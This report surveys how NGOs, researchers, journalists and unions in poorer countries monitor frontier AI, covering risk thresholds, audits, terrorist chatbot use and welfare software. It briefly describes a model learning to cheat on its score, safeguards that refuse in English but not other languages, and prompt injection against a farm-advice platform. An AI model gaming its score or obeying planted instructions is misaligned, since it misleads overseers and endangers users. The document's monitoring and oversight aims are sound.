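# How civil society in poorer countries monitors frontier AI

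## What is being monitored, and who does the monitoring?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft letters, answer medical questions, translate and write software. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build these models, and people almost everywhere use them. Monitoring means finding out what the models do once people use them and reporting the findings to somebody who can act on them. The companies do a good deal of this. Governments do some through AI safety institutes, which are state bodies that test advanced models (a few now have "security" in their names instead). Civil society includes NGOs, journalists, unions, community groups and researchers who act independently of governments and AI companies. In poorer countries, it has far fewer resources than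 either.

### The models

At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which are some months behind. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and with enough computing power can run and test it without asking permission. The three American companies don't release the parameters of their leading models, so outsiders can only send requests and examine the responses.

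Money explains much of the concentration. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, put the cost of training a prominent model in the millions of dollars and cite a forecast of $1 billion by 2027. They also report that almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States. Two civil society coalitions said in a joint statement of July 2026 that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of global AI data centre capacity. CIPESA (2026), a member of one of the coalitions, published the statement. Okolo and Raji worry that poorer countries will come to depend on systems "designed and optimized for contexts far removed" from their own. Monitors usually cannot repair the faults they find, and have to rely on people who may not read the language in which the fault occurred.

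More than 100 experts from over 30 countries worked on the second International AI Safety Report, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The press release, which the Australian news agency AAP carried, calls AI models' performance "jagged" because they achieve gold-medal results on mathematical olympiad questions but fail at some seemingly simple tasks. Developers add safeguards, meaning training and filters that are supposed to make a model refuse harmful requests. A monitor would want to know, among other things, whether these safeguards work in Bangla or Yoruba.

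### How people meet a model

A student in Nairobi opens ChatGPT on her phone and asks it a question. That is the plainest kind of contact.

A shopkeeper in Dhaka may write to a mobile-money company's help line without knowing that the company's software sends his message to a model in America and returns the model's reply. The software does this through an API, an interface that lets outside programs send requests to a company's model and receive answers. The developer charges by the token, the word fragment in which models read and write text. According to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, developing economies gain most from adapting affordable, task-specific "small AI" to local languages and needs, rather than from building frontier models. If governments take that advice, more people will use AI as the shopkeeper does, through another product.

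A city councillor in Recife who never uses an AI product may still have to deal with a fake recording of her voice that someone else made with one. *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* (Venturini and Meira, 2026) lists AI-enabled gender-based violence first among its examples of documented harm. Its other examples are predictive policing and face and emotion recognition, which usually run on narrower systems, so a well-documented AI harm is not always evidence about a frontier model.

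The number of people who use the models directly is less certain than the published percentages suggest. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that 97.5% of online adults surveyed in Kenya said they had used an AI tool in the past month. Microsoft's estimate for Kenya, reported by iAfrica, is 8.7% of the working-age population. The survey excluded everyone who is offline and relied on self-reports. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) explains that the company starts from usage data sent back by its own products, then adjusts for device share, internet access and population. Most Kenyans go online by phone rather than on a Windows computer, so the estimate depends heavily on these adjustments. The true figure is presumably somewhere between the two.

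Brazil has a more reliable figure, because interviewers spoke to 24,535 people in their homes. *50 million Brazilians already use AI* (2025), by the national survey centre Cetic.br, reports that 32% of internet users use generative AI. The share was 69% in the richest income class and 16% in the two poorest. Cetic.br also found that 39% of Brazilians with a mobile phone had run out of data at least once in three months, and that 41% of those could then use only certain apps, such as ones that a sponsor pays for. Until they top up, the only AI they can use is whatever those apps contain.

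By Microsoft's measure, 13.1% of working-age people in the "Global South" used generative AI in the first half of 2025, compared with 22.9% in the "Global North". By the second quarter of 2026, the shares were 16.2% and 28.8%, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The gap grew in percentage points, but the ratio hardly changed. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that Latin America and Africa are catching up with early adopters, but it counts only use of OpenAI's own product. Language seems to matter independently of wealth. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that people use AI less where low-resource languages dominate, as in Malawi and Laos, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Low-resource languages have little digital text for training or testing models, however many people speak them.

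### From a complaint to a reply

In an invented case, a group of clinics on the Kenyan coast offers pregnant women a chatbot on a messaging app, which a small Nairobi firm runs on an American model through the API. A woman eight months pregnant writes in Swahili that her bottle has burst, *chupa imepasuka*, a way of saying her waters have broken. The chatbot takes her literally and tells her to put on shoes and sweep up the glass. She stays at home and arrives at the clinic two days later with an infection.

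Someone first has to notice the failure, and here it is a nurse who asks why the patient waited and then asks to see the phone. She knows the idiom and the danger, and she also thinks to suspect the chatbot, which is not an obvious step. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes a nationally representative survey in South Africa, with 3,095 interviews, which found that around two-thirds of people had a very limited grasp of what the term "AI" refers to. A patient who does not think of the help line as AI will not report an AI failure. Venturini and Meira argue that affected communities identify such harms first, and that the harms rarely surface first in global datasets or scientific reviews. Both work for a digital rights group and so have a stake in the argument, but it fits this case well, since the firm's logs show only a polite answer and a customer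 who did not complain.

The nurse then records the exact words on both sides of the conversation, the date and time, what happened to the patient, and the patient's consent to the use of this information. She has to do this quickly because people lose phones and developers replace models. The case is an AI incident, an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to actual harm. If she had seen the chatbot's answer before the patient acted on it, the event would have been a "hazard", one that could have caused harm. She or a local reporter might then send the case to an incident database, a public collection compiled mostly from news reports and submissions.

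Linking the harm to a model is harder. The Nairobi firm may have put a translation program in front of the model, so that the model received an English sentence about a broken bottle and answered it sensibly. Or the firm may have switched to a cheaper model last month. Only the firm's records can show what happened, and it has little reason to share them with outsiders.

Repeated tests can show whether a chatbot's failure was a fluke. Models vary their answers from one run to the next, so a single screenshot proves that a failure happened but is almost no evidence of how often it happens. Suppose a research group collects 50 Swahili expressions about pregnancy and puts each of them 20 times to three models. Swahili-speaking midwives then have to read 3,000 answers. The group also needs to ask the same questions in plain English, to separate language problems from medical ones. Even then,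 it has tested only the models and not a clinic's chatbot, unless the firm behind the chatbot gives it access.

Before publishing, the NGO has to hide the patient's identity and decide how much warning to give the firm and the developer. The firm may not reply, or may only write a rule for this one phrase and leave the other 49 unchanged. The developer could improve the model's Swahili, and the health ministry could demand tests before any clinic offers a chatbot, but neither has to answer an NGO's letter. Venturini and Meira describe companies that use their lack of a legal presence in a country to avoid compliance, so the same system is scrutinized rigorously in one place and hardly at all in another.

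A research group can also start with a test rather than a patient, and find a weakness that has not yet hurt anyone, or anyone the group knows of. It then has to look for cases of harm.

### Audits, evaluations and other names

Writers often call nearly all of this monitoring an "audit", which makes their claims hard to compare. The clinic case helps distinguish the terms.

| Kind of work | What it is | In the clinic case |
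| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident report | A record of one event | The nurse's screenshots and notes |
| Evaluation | A structured test of what a model can do, or of how it behaves | The 3,000 answers and the midwives' grades |
| Audit | An independent, documented examination of a particular system in use or close to use | A check of the whole service, including the translation program and the handover to a nurse |
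| Investigative journalism | Reporting on who knew what, and who decided | A reporter's discovery that the firm had heard similar complaints before |
| Policy index | A comparison of countries' laws and policies | A score for Kenya's rules on AI |

The research group's 50 expressions would become a benchmark if the group published them with a scoring rule, so that others could compare models on them. An audit by an outsider is called second-party if those responsible for the system cooperate, and third-party if they do not. Third-party auditors see less of the system but have no obligations to those responsible for it. Independent audits of both kinds are scarce.

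Policy indexes are the furthest from the models. The Global Center on AI Governance brought together more than 150 researchers for the second edition of its Global Index on Responsible AI. They gathered over 100,000 data points on how countries approach the responsible use, development and governance of AI. Because the index assesses governments rather than models, a country could score well even if the chatbot still told women to sweep up the glass.

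### Who does the work

Digital rights groups are the most visible part of the field. Derechos Digitales, where Venturini is co-executive director, does research, advocacy and strategic litigation in Latin America. CIPESA, the Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa, lists submissions to national AI strategies, an analysis of AI governance trends across 14 African countries and participation in global policy debates, but no tests of models. A group can know a country's law and politics thoroughly and still lack anyone able to run the 3,000 questions.

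Research centres do work that is closer to technical monitoring. The ILINA Program in Nairobi researches AI safety and governance and brings African researchers into the field. Digital Futures Lab, in India, studies how technology changes societies in India and similar countries. It and the Global Center on AI Governance are founding members of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The Global Center is a team of 13 people with a strong base in South Africa. With the University of Cape Town, it also leads an AI safety hub, where community organisations are helping to draw up registers of AI harms to women and girls. In the clinic case, the nurse could send her notes to such a register.

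Newsrooms can knock on doors and protect a source inside a company, which research centres seldom can. Núcleo, in Brazil, reports on technology platforms and AI. Fact-checkers such as Africa Check and India's BOOM examine suspicious recordings and pictures every day, so they are often early to notice a new kind of fake. Unions can draw on what their members know about how companies make and clean up AI products, including things no outside test would reveal. In Nairobi, workers who had moderated content or labelled data for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT, mostly through outsourcing firms, voted in 2023 to form the African Content Moderators Union.

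Venturini and Meira think that such actors are often best placed to spot emerging harm, but that their work is often underfunded and cut off from international decisions. They want a permanent international mechanism for documenting AI harms, built mostly by connecting existing institutions.

### Which countries

Writers disagree about which countries make up the "Global South". Some mean former colonies, others poor countries, and others any country outside the rich countries' organisations. Okolo and Raji prefer "Global Majority", for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose people have been racialised as minorities. This definition is based on history and leaves room for argument about almost any particular country.

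This report defines "poorer countries" by income, as those that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income. Since July 2026 that has meant a gross national income of up to $14,375 per person, according to *World Bank Income Classification 2026* (2026) by Shankar IAS Parliament, an Indian coaching school for civil servants. The limit for the low-income group is $1,175, about a twelfth of that. ACPE's *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), a country list reposted by an American accreditor of pharmacy schools, puts Kenya, Bangladesh and India in the lower-middle-income group and Brazil and South Africa in the upper-middle-income group. The classification depends partly on population estimates, which can be revised. Togo left the low-income group in 2026 mainly because a census cut the estimate of its population by 11.7%, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and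 why?* (2026).

Two countries are hard to place by income alone. China is still upper-middle-income by this measure, but this report counts it among the makers of frontier AI because it builds frontier models. Chile is high-income, but the report includes Derechos Digitales, which was founded there, because the group works across a region where most people live in middle-income countries.

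## Which risks should groups in poorer countries watch for?

A research group that spends two months studying how models handle Swahili pregnancy idioms cannot use that time to test whether the same models would help someone poison a reservoir, and often there is no other group to do it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, estimates that at most about ten people work on AI safety in Africa, most of them alongside other jobs. The count is rough and presumably leaves out digital rights groups that would not call their work AI safety.

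Some people in the field want to concentrate on rare disasters that the most capable models could cause, and others on the harm that more ordinary systems already do. A third view is that both increasingly come from the same software. Much of the writing on this dispute is about Africa and comes from a small group of people. For example, Cecil Abungu, Stephanie Kasaon and Jonathan Shock co-authored both a detailed paper on severe risks in Africa and an African agenda for AI safety, so agreement between those papers is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones would be.

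### Sudden disasters

*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for watching severe risks. It starts from existing thresholds. The Anthropic and OpenAI safety policies it cites address risks of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

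Ireri and colleagues propose a different threshold for African countries. They would call a risk from a frontier model severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost a country 5% of its GDP (the value of what it produces in a year). They checked the casualty threshold against recent political violence, such as Côte d'Ivoire's post-election crisis, which killed at least 3,000 people in five months. Because some massacres take only days, they also count a risk as severe if it could kill or gravely injure hundreds of people within weeks.

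The economic threshold is the more original part, and the table applies it to four countries. South Africa's GDP is the 2026 estimate in Legit.ng's *IMF Names Africa's Top 10 Richest Economies for 2026*, and the other GDP figures are those Ireri and colleagues use. The last column shows a loss of $200 billion, which is their example of a disaster on the companies' scale.

| Country | GDP | 5% of GDP | A $200 billion loss, relative to GDP |
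| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million | 243 times |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | 154% |
| South Africa | $480 billion | $24 billion | 42% |
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | 6% |

A company that looks only for losses in the hundreds of billions will overlook events that could ruin almost any African economy.

The 5% rule has some odd effects, though. In São Tomé and Príncipe, a wave of fraud or a long failure of the government's payment system might reach the $41 million threshold, so a monitor there would have to watch for fairly ordinary events. In South Africa, a disaster that destroyed $10 billion of property would be catastrophic by California's standard but fall well short of 5% of GDP. A loss spread over several countries could stay below the threshold in each. Ireri and colleagues call the precise level debatable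 and expect to adjust it.

They then break risk into hazard (the source of danger), vulnerability (the weakness that lets the hazard do damage) and exposure (where the two meet). Their example is the malaria eradication campaign that the World Health Organization led from 1955, using much the same strategy everywhere. It succeeded in many regions and failed in Africa, where the hazard was the same but health systems were weaker and the affected areas were large.

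Testing a model in a San Francisco office mostly measures the hazard, not how vulnerable people are to it elsewhere. In sub-Saharan Africa, fewer health workers are available to catch a model's bad answer, with 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people against the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal health coverage. Only 40% of the region's health facilities have reliable electricity. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, also expect risks from advanced AI to hit Africa disproportionately hard.

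Two further conditions, amplification and suddenness, limit which risks qualify. Amplification means that the harm would not have crossed the threshold without frontier AI. Suddenness means that the harm arrives too fast for people and governments to cope. Suppose a militia that already has a radio station uses a model to write incitement in six local languages, and 3,000 people die within a month. The killing is sudden, but it meets the amplification condition only if far fewer people would have died without the model, which would be hard to show. Ireri and colleagues set this high bar to direct scarce resources to the cases where AI matters most. They also concede that a framework built on amplifying existing dangers does not cover entirely new ones.

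They conclude that there is no specifically African kind of misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what people intended. Developers everywhere use the same training mathematics and basic designs, so a model that learns to cheat on its score will do so in Lagos as well as in London. The data do differ, and existing faults can come to light when a model meets situations unlike those in its training. For instance, it might refuse dangerous biology questions in English but answer them in another language. If this is right, African testers do not need a separate theory of misalignment, and their findings matter to users everywhere. However, the argument is theoretical and rests partly on the very general premise that all human data come from one underlying distribution.

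Critics call this kind of work a luxury. The Nigerian investor Tony Elumelu has said that Africa should not even talk about AI while it lacks electricity. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, reply that AI risks such as disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are already present in Africa. This is a stronger argument for addressing everyday harms than for addressing the disasters that Ireri and colleagues have in mind. Iluobe and Selvan also say that large technology firms help to decide which issues governments treat as urgent.

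Government neglect is a better reason to watch for severe risks, and Iluobe and Selvan's own evidence supports it. They read 35 speeches and statements from ten African governments and the African Union, along with national strategies. When governments discussed risk, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybercrime and jobs. They said very little about concentrated power or increasingly capable frontier models. Speeches show what governments like to talk about and are poor evidence of what they do, but civil society groups may wait a long time for their governments to raise these subjects.

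### Slow harm

Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a model can do, such as deceive people, help to make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Deployment risks arise when an institution puts a system to use among particular people. Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, accepts that model risks are legitimate concerns. She objects that international safety work increasingly measures them and overlooks deployment risks.

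Orembo argues that a model can pass every frontier safety test and still be unsafe in another country. Her examples are undramatic: a credit-scoring system that quietly excludes informal workers, a digital identity programme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse, and an automated welfare system that stops a payment and offers no way to appeal. The same software might do little damage in a country where most workers have payslips and a court can order the welfare office to pay. Safety rules tend to assume these conditions. A transparency report, for example, may change nothing unless a regulator or a newspaper acts on it.

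The two sides disagree mainly about whether a severe risk has to be sudden. Ireri and colleagues would treat a thousand deaths over a decade as a societal impact of AI rather than a severe risk, partly because they assume that slow harm is easier to manage and recover from. Orembo calls slow harm "existential". Her point about institutions counts against their assumption, because slow harm is easier to manage only where somebody keeps records and somebody else has the power to act on them. Ireri and colleagues do not dismiss slow harm, but they say it needs different methods, so a group with one budget still has to choose which kind of harm to monitor.

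Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) wrote in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the main AI risks in the Global South had more to do with long-standing extraction, exclusion and marginalisation than with system failures. Silva and Oduro (2026) go further in *Whose Safety?*, arguing that whether a harm is classed as "catastrophe" or "bias" depends on who is harmed rather than how severe the harm is. They note that most companies' frontier safety policies have no trigger for discriminatory harm; NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions.

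Silva and Oduro also used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers they counted as safety research, only 0.8% drew on deployed systems, which supports Orembo. But only 28 papers, or 1.3%, dealt mainly with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, so research on catastrophic risk has hardly crowded out other work at these conferences. The 1.3% figure is probably too low, because the classification used only titles and abstracts and put each paper under one main topic, and much work on interpreting or attacking models is motivated by catastrophic risk.

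If deployment matters most, monitors need to measure something other than the model. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) recommends measuring impacts. A model becomes a system only when someone builds it into a service, and the system has an impact only when it changes what happens to somebody. The paper gives the example of a landslide warning, which is worth little unless the state can get it from a dashboard to a village and rescue people there. It argues that the most useful evidence is what happened to the people a system scored, flagged or advised. Outsiders can often gather this evidence from public outcomes, users' reports and experiments, without access to the model's parameters. Galdon Clavell and Magaard both work for Eticas, which carries out audits of this kind, so they have a decade of experience but also an interest in recommending the approach.

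This approach has two weaknesses. First, Galdon Clavell and Magaard themselves say that impact data mostly do not exist, because developers have no incentive to collect them and those who use the systems often lack the means. Second, outcomes can be measured only after the harm has happened. An evaluator can learn a good deal from a thousand rejected loan applications, but waiting for harm is not an acceptable way to study the risk of biological weapons.

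A group that follows Orembo may also end up monitoring something other than frontier models, since credit scores, identity databases and welfare formulas usually run on narrower software, as predictive policing does. Those systems may well deserve the attention more than frontier models do.

### Services that run on frontier models

The third view is that this separation is breaking down, because local services increasingly run on foreign general-purpose models. Ireri and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Anthropic and the same foundation followed in May with a $200 million partnership for health, education and economic programmes in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard fear that this will leave a generation of services running on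 a single commercial model, evaluated with its vendor's own benchmarks.

Eticas assessed a farm-advice platform in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The platform searches a collection of agricultural sources, and a language model writes an answer from the results. The platform's team had checked answers against prepared questions and used human reviewers for sensitive topics. But it had no structured defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, and no plan for AI incidents. Several organisations supplied the data, models and services, so it was unclear who would be responsible if a farmer received bad advice.

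The two kinds of risk are hard to separate here. A model may tend to obey planted instructions, and its developer can test for that, but whether such an instruction ever reaches a farmer depends on the platform. A monitor who examined only the model or only the platform would miss part of the risk.

The overlap in scale is less clear. If an attacker corrupted the advice for a whole season and a million Kenyan farmers lost $300 each, the total loss would be $300 million. That would be a disaster for the farmers but only about 0.2% of Kenya's GDP. For losses to reach 5% of GDP, more than 21 million farmers would have to lose that much.

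The clinics could reach the threshold for a severe risk more easily. Suppose all 1,000 use the same model, and an update makes it worse at recognising one danger sign. Two additional deaths per clinic over a few months would total 2,000, which is enough to meet the threshold. A single clinic probably wouldn't notice. Someone would have to pool the records and estimate how many patients would have died without the tool, since understaffed clinics make mistakes too and the tool may save more people than it harms. This example is invented, but it shows how everyday errors could add up to a severe failure when many places depend on the same model.

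So the third view holds for some risks and not for others. A welfare formula can ruin a family without any frontier model, and someone who wants help with a pathogen does not need a farm-advice platform. Iluobe and Selvan argue that near-term and longer-term safety are complementary because disinformation, for example, weakens the democratic oversight that might later restrain powerful AI. That is a good reason for the field as a whole to work on both, but a group of four people still has limited time.

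### The African agenda

In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, 25 researchers and practitioners try to set priorities for the whole continent (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025). They follow the International AI Safety Report in sorting risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks, and cover election interference, surveillance, fraud, abuse of women and girls, bias, lost jobs and electronic waste. They do not rank these risks. One heading includes "loss of control", but the text beneath it is about autonomous weapons, mercenaries and extremist groups such as Boko Haram, not about a model that escapes its developers' control.

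The nearest thing to a ranking is the order of their five proposals:

1. a policy approach that puts first the human rights of those most vulnerable to AI's social and economic harms
2. an African AI safety institute
3. public education about AI
4. an early warning system for fake content and manipulation, with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages
5. an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security

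The first and fourth proposals focus more on harms that people already suffer. The second could also cover severe risks, because the institute would seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models as well as test local ones. One of Segun and colleagues' examples also fits the third view, since it describes an everyday political harm done with a frontier model. OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments during Ghana's presidential election.

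This agenda is broad enough to suit a continent-wide effort better than a small NGO. Ireri and colleagues suggest a division of labour that would let a small NGO contribute to work on severe risks without testing models itself. AI specialists, probably abroad, would estimate how a model's abilities are likely to change. African health officials, biosecurity specialists and conflict analysts would estimate what those abilities could do where they live: how many people might misuse them, how vulnerable the population is, and whether anyone could stop a crisis from spreading.

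## How do journalists and field researchers document harm?

In July 2026 the University of Cambridge published a study of how Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeastern Nigeria, used frontier models. Its evidence came from talking to former fighters, so no test in a San Francisco office could have produced it. This is the kind of local evidence about severe risk that Ireri and colleagues want. Other field evidence comes from workers who sue, reporters who obtain documents, and fact-checkers who send suspicious recordings to specialists. They can often show that somebody was harmed, but it is much harder to show that a particular model contributed.

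### Interviews with former fighters

Antonia Juelich, who wrote the study, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the movement, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. She had by then worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, but she says in France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that it still took a lot of trust-building to get people to open up. Her doctoral thesis, *Turbulence and Stability* (Juelich, 2024), is about civilians who cooperated with the insurgency.

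The former members said that commanders had consulted chatbots before, during and after attacks. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Earlier research had mostly found jihadists using AI for propaganda. In the podcast *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), Juelich says this is partly because researchers can find propaganda online but can't see what commanders ask chatbots.

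There are some reasons to believe the accounts. In repeat interviews, a researcher can ask the same question twice and compare the answers. The movement's two factions are rivals, yet former members of both described special AI units and training by outsiders. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what he had begun to find in his own work.

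But former fighters may exaggerate their importance, play down their own decisions or misremember. The sample was also not random. According to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, it included former commanders, who were the right people to ask because the factions mostly kept ordinary fighters away from AI. The evidence on explosives seems to come from only about ten of the 27, judging by what Juelich told Al Jazeera in an article that Dominican Republic Post ran as *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026).

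The chatbots' effect is even less certain. HSToday reports that the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Some interviewees told Juelich about people who had died in experiments with explosives after apparently following a chatbot's instructions. She could not tell whether the instructions were wrong or the people had carried them out badly, so the study leaves open whether the case meets Ireri and colleagues' amplification condition. OECD's *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, omits this uncertainty and describes the misuse as "directly" improving the group's capabilities.

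The study also isn't evidence about the models of late 2026, because the companies have replaced their models several times since the events it covers. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), Juelich writes that she held the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026, and she dates the events from 2023 to the first half of 2025. Only one former militant could speak about 2025, according to *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, an AFP report carried by eNCA.

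The companies' main reply was also that their safeguards have improved. Google went further in The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*, where a spokesman said that the company's experts had reviewed the work and found the responses neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic described their policies and safeguards in Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). In the published replies, neither company said whether it had looked for the fighters' accounts or found any.

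For newer models, tests are better evidence than interviews. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit that monitors extremists online, sent more than 2,300 requests drawn from real cases to 27 models and got usable information 32% of the time. According to Juelich, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable attack plans for its investigators. These results suggest that the problem is not solved, but they do not show what Boko Haram is doing now.

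People who talk to researchers in a war take risks. A former fighter may face revenge from old comrades or arrest by the state, and notes or a phone can give him away. *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (2026) describes this danger among volunteers in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, which are local aid groups. Armed men searched phones and could treat messages or search histories as evidence of support for the other side, which could lead to detention or death. One volunteer left his phone at the hospital or hid it. Another refused to give an AI tool handwritten lists of the people her group helped, even to convert them into a document. A researcher who wants to transcribe interviews with an AI service must also decide whether to share sensitive information, because the recording goes to a company.

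A group in Maiduguri, the largest city in the conflict area, would have spoken the languages needed for this study and perhaps earned trust sooner. But its researchers would also have lived near their interviewees' relatives and enemies, with no university abroad to return to. The group would have needed several years of salaries, legal advice on contact with a banned organisation, safe storage for the recordings, and money to move anyone whose name got out. A one-year project grant would cover very little of that.

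Juelich briefed Google and Anthropic before publication, and The New York Times saw the paper in advance. The Nigerian newspaper Leadership then covered the study through the American report, in Ndagi's *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots, Movies To Refine Attack Tactics, Report Says*. A Nigerian NGO with the same 57 interviews might also have struggled to get a reply from Google or Anthropic.

### Workers' testimony and lawsuits

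In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in the American magazine *Time* that workers in Nairobi took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for helping to make ChatGPT less toxic. The workers, from the outsourcing firm Sama, read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognise such text.

Perrigo interviewed four of the workers, who stayed anonymous to protect their livelihoods, and read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips. Labellers often do not know whose model they are working on, but the documents showed three contracts between Sama and OpenAI, worth about $200,000 in total. OpenAI confirmed that Sama's staff had worked on the filter. The workers and Sama still disagreed on basic facts such as the quota, which workers remembered as 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift and Sama put at 70.

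This is good evidence of how OpenAI made ChatGPT, but it shows very little about how ChatGPT treats a user in Kenya. A labeller might reveal that nobody checked the Swahili examples. A research group would then know where to look, but it would still have to test ChatGPT in Swahili.

In July 2023 four former Sama workers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate their working conditions. The better-known court cases concern Facebook. Daniel Motaung, a moderator from South Africa, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in Nairobi in May 2022. A group that grew to 185 moderators sued the next year after losing their jobs. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it, but the Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024. In December 2024 the moderators filed medical reports in which a Nairobi psychiatrist diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder.

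By then, the courts had taken more than two years to settle where the moderators could sue, and had not yet decided whether Meta had harmed them. The ruling on jurisdiction could still matter for any frontier model developer with no legal presence in Kenya. A court can also order a company to disclose documents, which no NGO can do.

The workers take much of the risk in documenting harm. Confidentiality agreements forbid many of them to describe their work, and one who speaks out may not find another job in such a small industry. Many of the Facebook moderators had come to Nairobi from other African countries, so losing their jobs could also mean losing the right to stay in Kenya. Few could have paid for years of litigation themselves. Foxglove, a British legal NGO, supported the Kenyan lawyers.

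### Investigative reporting

Few newsrooms can spare a reporter for most of a year. The Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that supports journalism, tries to help through its AI Accountability Network, whose fellows receive a grant and work alongside reporters in other countries on similar stories.

Kumar Sambhav, a fellow in 2022, investigated welfare software in the Indian state of Telangana with Tapasya, a journalist at The Reporters' Collective, and the researcher Divij Joshi. Al Jazeera published the story in January 2024. It centres on Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad whose family lost its card for subsidised food because the state's records listed her husband, a rickshaw puller, as owning a car. The software had apparently matched him to a car owner with a similar name.

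One family's case could have been a clerical error, so the reporters had to find out how the system worked and how often it failed. The software, Samagra Vedika, matches people's records across government databases and flags those who seem too well-off to qualify for help. The reporters obtained documents about it through freedom-of-information requests, but the state refused to release the source code, saying that the company that built the software had rights over it.

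Official figures show that Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019. In April 2022, after a petition by the activist S.Q. Masood, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check cancelled cards in person. By that July, officials had processed 205,734 requests for a recheck and found 15,471 of the applicants eligible, or 7.5%. The 7.5% covers only people who asked for a recheck, so it leaves out families who had given up or moved away.

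The court order came almost two years before the article, so the reporters don't deserve credit for the rechecks. But they explained why the state had cut off families like Bee's, which gave others something specific to examine. A few months later, Amnesty International published a technical study of this type of record-matching.

Samagra Vedika is not a frontier model. If the state had used a chatbot built on one, the reporters could have found the rejected families and the contract in the same way. But freedom-of-information laws apply to public bodies, so the reporters could have obtained at most what the state had kept, and the model's developer would not have had to give them anything.

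Sources inside a government or company risk their jobs by talking, and people who live on welfare may fear the officials who decide their claims. In some places, surveillance makes even meeting a source risky. In the podcast by Byman and colleagues, Tricia Bacon, who studies terrorist groups in East Africa, says that Somalia's government has put up cameras across Mogadishu that track vehicles and drivers, and is about to deploy AI that monitors social media in Somali. The cameras also record journalists who drive across the city to meet sources. The surveillance is meant to help fight al-Shabaab, but Bacon warns that such tools end up being used for more than counter-terrorism.

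### Checking suspected deepfakes

Fact-checkers usually start with a recording that is already spreading. They look for the original, compare the place and clothes with other footage, and ask the person shown about it. If that fails, they can pass the file to specialists. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence, runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects fact-checkers and journalists with forensic experts around the world.

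In 2023, two audio clips seemed to capture Palanivel Thiagarajan, then finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, accusing members of his own party of corruption. He called the clips fabricated. Nilesh Christopher of *Rest of World* had experts examine them through WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. The experts could not determine whether the first clip, which was short and noisy, was genuine, but they judged the second authentic. Expert checks can expose false denials as well as fakes, though some are inconclusive.

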